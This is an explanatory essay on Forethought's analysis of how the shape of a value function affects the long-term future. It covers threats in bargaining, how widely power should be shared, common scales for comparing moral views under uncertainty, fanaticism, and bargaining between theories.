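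Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Alice could commit to making the world worse by Bob's standards unless he gives her some of his resources. Two people who trade both prefer the result to never having met, but if Alice threatens Bob, he would have preferred a world without her, whether or not he gives in. Even if nobody carries out a threat, resources pass from people who care about the good to people willing to make threats, and those with the best values may be the least willing to make them.

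Carrying out threats is worse, because it creates what someone wanted to prevent. A footnote in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats in the worst possible way. If bads count as much as goods, the value of the future on a linear view falls from 1 to 0.98. If bads count 100 times as much, it falls to −0.01, which is worse than nothing.

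The shape of the value function affects the damage far more than the weight does. Suppose bads fill 1% of resources, which is 10^20 star systems in the running example, and goods fill the other 99%. With joint aggregation, the score stays just under 1 because the goods far outweigh the bads. With separate aggregation, the score falls to about 0 if there is a floor and to −7 × 10^19 if there isn't. Someone with either of the separate views would also have reason to concede almost anything to stop a threat against a single star system, which makes them easy to exploit.

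A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued that vast numbers of bad lives are unlikely, because people who would rather be dead could end their lives. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. The argument also doesn't cover animals and captives, who can't always end their lives. Threats are especially worrying because the person making the threat chooses whatever the victim most wants to avoid.

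Laws against blackmail and duress already prohibit some threats. Forethought notes that they don't prohibit all threats that would destroy value, which may mean that it is hard to define which threats to prohibit. Forethought is unsure whether groups with very different values would agree on a system that reliably prohibited value-destroying threats, or whether such a system would last.

### The verdict for each shape

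*Convergence and Compromise* combines these considerations to assess whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future. The answer depends on which view is correct and on whether people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

| Correct view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, joint aggregation, bads don't weigh much more than goods | Likely | Yes |
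| Ceiling, joint aggregation, bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Yes |
| Ceiling, separate aggregation, floor at least as deep | Unlikely; net value at most zero | Yes |
| Ceiling, separate aggregation, no floor or a much deeper one | Unlikely; probably worse than nothing | Yes |
| No ceiling, bads don't weigh much more than goods | Uncertain; unlikely unless other views want compatible things | No |
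| No ceiling, bads weigh much more | Unlikely | No |

The verdict in the second row seems too pessimistic. Forethought reasons that the bads reduce the value of the goods, but with joint aggregation and a low ceiling, they reduce it very little until they outweigh the goods. If threats take 1% of resources and goods fill the rest, the bads outweigh the goods only when they count about 99 times as much. At 50 times, the future still scores just under 1, compared with 0.49 on a linear view.

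For the two views with separate aggregation, the right-hand column is too optimistic. Forethought pointed out in an earlier essay that one bad star system is enough to spoil the future on such a view. People can produce that much misery through indifference or cruelty, without threatening anyone. Trade would help, because people who object to the misery could pay others to stop causing it. But they would need a deal with nearly every group in the universe, and a single group that refused could keep the future below 0.5.

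Forethought concludes that preventing threats would be worth a considerable sacrifice, because most of these views are so sensitive to them. It also concludes that giving a small share of resources to groups whose values are easily satisfied would require little sacrifice. This is especially attractive to someone with a linear view, who could satisfy many such groups by giving up a few galaxies out of 20 billion.

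#### How many groups should have power?

Trade also affects how widely we should want power to be shared. OscarD, commenting on the summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse, pointed out that concentrating power makes the outcome more variable. Suppose 1% of people have good values. If everyone has equal power, they control 1% of it. If one person chosen at random becomes dictator, there is a 1% chance that good values control everything. On a linear view without trade, both arrangements have an expected value of 1% of all possible value. But if trade lets people with 1% of the power achieve half of all possible value, sharing power is 50 times better. MacAskill confirmed that he had intended this argument.

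Moorhouse replied that views on which good things have diminishing returns tend to be more sensitive to bad things, and that more groups might also mean more bad things. This is a serious worry under separate aggregation. If 1,000 independent groups each have a 1% chance of creating a star system of misery, the chance that none of them does is about one in 23,000, while a single dictator with the same tendencies would have a 99% chance of avoiding it. So someone who aggregates separately may have reason to prefer a dictatorship, unless trade or law can restrain all 1,000 groups. But the dictator would probably not be a random person, and as OscarD noted, people who seek power tend to have worse values than average.

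## Choosing when the right shape is unknown

Whether to share power widely, like many of the choices above, depends on the shape of the value function, and few people can be certain which shape is right. One response is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. We work out how good each option is on each view, then average the results, weighting each view by our credence in it (how likely we think it is to be true). This requires knowing how much a unit of value on one view is worth on another, which the views themselves don't specify.

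### Why an average needs a common scale

Forethought illustrates the problem with three views, each with a credence of one third:

| View | Worst future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ceiling and floor | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ceiling without floor | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The 0.0001 and the −10,000 stand in for more extreme numbers, which in the running example are 10^-22 and about −7 × 10^21.

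If we average each column, common-sense utopia scores 0.533, so a guaranteed utopia is as good as a 53% chance of the best future. But multiplying all the linear view's numbers by 10,000 would change the averages to about 0.87 for utopia and 3,334 for the best future, without changing how that view ranks any gamble. A 0.026% chance of the best future would then be as good as a guaranteed utopia.

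Setting extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 is a harmless convention within one view, but doing so for every view assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally whichever view is true. The best future is worth 10,000 common-sense utopias on the linear view and only 1.25 on the others. Making it equally valuable on all three views therefore requires a single utopia to be worth 8,000 times as much if value has a ceiling as it is if value is linear, which is hard to justify.

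### A safe option and an ambitious one

Forethought compares two options. The safe one has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. With the figures above, their expected values are:

| Option | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling without floor |
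|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ambitious | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 |

There are several ways to put these columns on one scale, depending on what we assume the views agree about:

- **Extinction to best.** The views agree on the size of this difference, so the numbers stay as they are.
- **Worst to best.** The views agree on the whole range. We divide the first two columns by 2 and the third by 10,001.
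- **Worst to extinction.** The views agree on how bad the worst future is, so we divide the third column by 10,000.
- **Pairwise.** The linear view and the view without a floor agree about bads, since badness grows in proportion to scale on both. The two views with a ceiling agree about goods. This multiplies the linear column by 10,000.

With equal credence in each view, the averages are:

| Scale | Safe | Ambitious |
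|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Pairwise | 167 | 1,667 |

The units differ from row to row, so values can only be compared within a row. Forethought's chart uses a separate spreadsheet with further assumptions, so its figures may differ from these, but the essay reports the same winners for the first and last scales.

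On the extinction-to-best scale, the view without a floor almost entirely determines the choice. If we split the remaining credence equally between the other two views, a credence of 0.02% in the view without a floor is enough to make the safe option better. On the pairwise scale, the linear view's preference for the ambitious option is worth about 5,500 units, which outweighs the roughly 1,000 units at stake on the view without a floor.

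Another advantage of the pairwise scale is that a future confined to one solar system has nearly the same value on all three views. Common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the linear view and 0.8 on the other two. The views differ in how much a second utopia, or a billionth, would add. That seems the right way to describe a dispute about shape, since everyone in it agrees about how happy the first utopia's inhabitants are.

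### The size of the universe

Forethought rejects the first three scales because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the linear view, that discovery makes the best future a billion times better, but the extinction-to-best scale still sets its value at 1. Saving one planet would therefore count for a billionth of what it did before on the linear view, but for just as much as before on a view with a low ceiling.

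So a person who gave some weight to the linear view would start to ignore it in everyday decisions merely because she had read about distant galaxies. This is a strong objection, because the discovery should, if anything, make her think that more is at stake. The pairwise scale avoids the problem because it fixes the value of a given amount of misery, regardless of how much more the universe could contain.

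### Giving each view an equal say

Another approach is meant to stop any view from having more influence than its credence warrants. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue for giving every theory's values the same variance, the average squared distance from their mean. This involves dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

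The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version of equalising the range, which looks simpler but depends only on each view's two extremes. In the paper's example, Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian view whose limits are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% credence in a view that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying. If both views have the same range, the lie is as wrong on one as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the other, so she must tell the truth. Equalising variances handles this case better. The absolutist view sorts nearly every option into one of two widely separated groups, which gives it a large variance for its range, so equalising variances shrinks the differences in value it assigns.

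The paper also has two formal arguments. In the first, each theory is a point in a space with one axis for every option, and its influence is its distance from the nearest theory that ranks all options equally. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the values it assigns to the options. In the second, theories are like voters, and each should gain the same amount, by its own standard, from a tiny increase in its credence. Both arguments depend on choices one could reject. For example, a different measure of distance in the first leads to equalising the range instead.

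To calculate a variance, we also need to decide which options or outcomes to include. If we include only the options in the current choice, the method can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. With two options, it also reduces to a vote weighted by credence, so the safe option would win by two thirds to one third, however bad the ambitious option looked to the views that opposed it. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore prefer to include every choice a person might face, weighted by the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence (her fundamental prior).

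#### What it recommends

Forethought reports that variance makes the two options look about equally attractive, with the safe one slightly ahead. The result is sensitive to the prior, as a calculation with only the four futures above shows. Let the prior probability be 5% for the best future and 45% for common-sense utopia, with most of the rest on extinction:

| Prior probability of the worst future | Safe | Ambitious |
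|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.34 |

The ranking switches when the prior probability of the worst future is about 0.24%. Making that future less likely in the prior makes the ambitious option look worse. On the view without a floor, nearly all the variance comes from the worst future, so lowering its prior probability from 1% to 0.1% cuts the standard deviation from about 995 to 316. Dividing by a smaller number gives more weight to the ambitious option's 10% chance of the worst future. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between those two priors, so we can't use variance to settle this choice.

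### Should linear views count for more?

Forethought tentatively concludes that the difference between extinction and the best future should count for more on a linear view than on a view with a ceiling, because the two approaches it finds most plausible, variance and the pairwise method, both give this result. If so, linear views should dominate choices between options that are better than extinction, and the fairest way to deal with uncertainty is fussy. Forethought's 2026 paper considers five common scales, and on each of them the best future is no better if value has a reasonable ceiling than if it doesn't. One of these scales assumes that all views agree on how much some small, specified difference matters, such as whether you stubbed your toe today.

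Under both favoured methods, the best future is worth more on the linear view than on the view with a ceiling and a floor, but the size of the difference varies greatly. It is worth 10,000 times as much on the pairwise scale, and only about twice as much with variance and the second prior above.

Even that advantage may disappear if the prior includes universes of other sizes. Suppose the prior gives a 1% chance to a universe with a million times our resources. This raises a linear view's standard deviation roughly 100,000-fold, so the view has about 1/100,000 as much influence if the universe turns out to be the size of ours. If the prior allows for universes of any size, the variance could be infinite, leaving the view with no influence. A footnote in Forethought's essay makes the related point that, before knowing what the world is like, people with unbounded views would want most of their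 influence in worlds where they could create far more value than is possible here. They should therefore have very little influence in this one. Variance thus gives much weaker support to Forethought's conclusion than the pairwise scale does.

#### The weight of the downside

Forethought limits its claim to options that are better than extinction. On the view without a floor, the ambitious option isn't better than extinction, and many real choices carry some risk of terrible futures. In such cases, this view can dominate even on the pairwise scale. It gives misery the same weight as the linear view does, but gives almost no weight to happiness beyond the first few utopias. Someone with equal credence in both views therefore acts much like someone with a linear view who gives bads double weight. If she had nine times as much credence in the view without a floor as in the linear one, she would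 give bads ten times the weight they have on the linear view, and the ambitious option would be worse than extinction.

In the introduction to the series, MacAskill draws on unpublished work to estimate that moral uncertainty should make bads count 4 to 10 times as much as goods. The ambitious option is still better than extinction at the lower end of that range but not at the upper end.

### Fanaticism between theories

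The pairwise scale may fit the views best, but it also brings back the problem that led many people to accept a ceiling. Suppose someone choosing between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 0.001% chance of the best future is almost certain that the running example's ceiling-and-floor function is right, but has a tiny credence in the linear view. If the two functions have the same slope at zero, she should take the gamble whenever that credence is above about one in 10^17. Hardly anyone could honestly claim to be more certain than that about a question in moral philosophy.

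Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues more generally that a theory with a tiny credence can determine every decision if enough is at stake on it. Bounding each theory's value function doesn't help, because a person who is truly uncertain will have some credence in an unbounded one. Baker also doubts that we could claim to know that all such theories are false.

Putting a ceiling on every theory might not keep the average across theories finite. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, argues that theories can share a universal scale. If they do, any theory, even one with a low ceiling, has amplified versions that rank everything in the same order but with, say, a million times the stakes. Unless credence in these versions falls faster than their stakes rise, the average has no finite value, as in the St Petersburg game.

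The book's main reply is that fanaticism also arises under uncertainty about ordinary facts, and that whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it here. But one of the leading solutions there is a ceiling on value, which fails when we are unsure whether value has a ceiling.

Equalising variances limits the influence of high-stakes theories, but Baker objects that it does so by ignoring real differences in what is at stake. Suppose a person has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that teaches people to take it easy. Equalising variances would give bowling as much weight as saving lives. Intuitively, she should lean heavily towards helping the poor, because far more is at stake if Singer is right than if he is wrong.

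#### Uncertainty about the scale

*Moral Uncertainty* also suggests dividing credence between rival scales for comparing moral theories. In its example, Doug could save ten lives by telling a lie. He is nearly certain of utilitarianism but has a small credence in an absolutist view that forbids all lying. If the two theories agree about the value of a life, the lie is infinitely wrong on the absolutist view, and Doug must not tell it. If they instead agree about how bad a lie is, saving lives is infinitely important on utilitarianism. Doug can treat these as two versions of utilitarianism, and even a small credence in the version that makes saving lives infinitely important is enough to justify the lie.

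This doesn't give a stable answer for the safe and ambitious options, because the result depends on which view's numbers we hold fixed, even when the scales and credences stay the same. Suppose we split our credence evenly between the extinction-to-best scale and the pairwise scale. If we fix the numbers for the two views with a ceiling, the linear view's numbers are multiplied by either 1 or 10,000, and the ambitious option wins. If we fix the linear view's numbers instead, the other views' numbers are multiplied by either 1 or 1/10,000, and the safe option wins.

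A universal scale would settle which calculation is right if we could tell where each view sits on it. To place them, the book recommends relying on intuition and theoretical arguments, and changing as little as possible when moving from one theory to another. For example, someone who used to favour her family might decide that it is arbitrary which people she is related to. She should then probably raise strangers to her family's level of importance, not lower her family to theirs. By the same reasoning, a person who comes to doubt that value has a ceiling has a reason to think further utopias matter more than she believed, but no reason to think the first matters less. This supports something close to the pairwise scale, including its fanaticism.

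In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins suggests replacing the values each theory assigns to options with how much the agent wants each option, supposing that theory is true. One person's desires could provide a common scale for comparing the theories. But two people with the same credences might make opposite choices, because one would care far more than the other about distant galaxies if the linear view were true.

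### Doing without a common scale

The simplest way to avoid comparing views is to act on the one with the highest credence. Someone with 40% credence in the linear view and 30% in each of the others would choose the ambitious option, even though she thinks there is a 60% chance that the safe one is better. The result also depends on how we count views. If she split her credence in the linear view between two versions, such as total utilitarianism and a critical-level view, each might have less credence than the other views.

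Gustafsson raises a deeper problem in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. This method can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory the person has any credence in. Suppose a person is evenly divided between a linear view and a view with a ceiling, and an argument she is about to read is equally likely to tip her either way. She will then receive an offer worth 1 on the view she has come to favour and −10 on the other. If she follows her favourite view, she will accept. Before she reads the argument, the expected value of accepting is −4.5 on each view, while the expected value of declining is 0. Gustafsson argues that the problem extends to other methods that avoid comparing value between theories, including variance normalisation.

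#### Bargaining between views

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) propose imagining each theory as a trader who owns a share of our resources equal to our credence in it. If the traders have nothing to gain from a deal, each spends its share as it likes. A donor torn between deworming pills and local soup kitchens would then divide her money between them.

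In other cases, the traders can do better by cooperating. Suppose Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. A fertility charity is good on one view and a contraception charity is good on the other, so if she divides her money between them, the two gifts cancel out. Malaria nets do some good on both views, so the traders agree to spend everything on nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among possible deals with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the traders' gains. One might use the same method for groups dividing the universe. Multiplying one view's numbers by 10,000 raises every product by the same factor and leaves the best deal unchanged, so a theory can't dominate the choice just because its numbers are large.

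The safe and ambitious options can't be divided the way money can. For such choices, each view's trader gets a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the credence in that view, and the traders can make deals before the draw. With only two options, they have no deal to make. The linear view's trader has a one-third chance of winning and would pick the ambitious option. Otherwise, one of the other traders wins and picks the safe one. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open whether to hold the lottery or take the more likely option, which here is the safe one.

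A compromise would change this. Suppose a third option has a 30% chance of the best future, a 55% chance of common-sense utopia and a 15% chance of extinction:

| | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling without floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lottery | 0.23 | 0.71 | −333 |
| The compromise | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The compromise ranks first under none of the three views, but it ranks above the lottery under all of them, and it is the Nash solution. The ambitious option would still have the highest average on the pairwise scale.

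Bargaining implicitly puts the theories on a common scale. The blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes the Nash solution as a way of rescaling the theories collectively, because any deal that can't be improved for everyone also maximises some weighted sum of their values. In the example, the Nash solution's weights count one unit on the view without a floor, measured on the extinction-to-best scale, as about one five-thousandth of a unit on the linear view. The worst-to-best scale implies nearly the same ratio. But the weights from bargaining change with the set of options, so they don't measure how much is really at stake on each view.

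The result also depends on which choices we consider together. Hilary Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which Jenny decides whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to fund homeless support or work against extinction. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Under utilitarianism, killing the one is slightly better, but preventing extinction matters far more. Under common-sense morality, helping the homeless is slightly better, but not killing matters far more. If Jenny considers both choices together, she follows each view on the choice that matters more under it, so she lets the two die and funds work against extinction. If she considers them separately, she can't trade a concession on one choice for a concession on the other.

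Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the options to bargain over are the plans a person can decide on now. This works for Jenny, who can easily decide both matters at once. It is less helpful for choices about the long-term future, because anything a view gets in return for giving way today may come centuries later, and nobody alive now can decide what people will do then.
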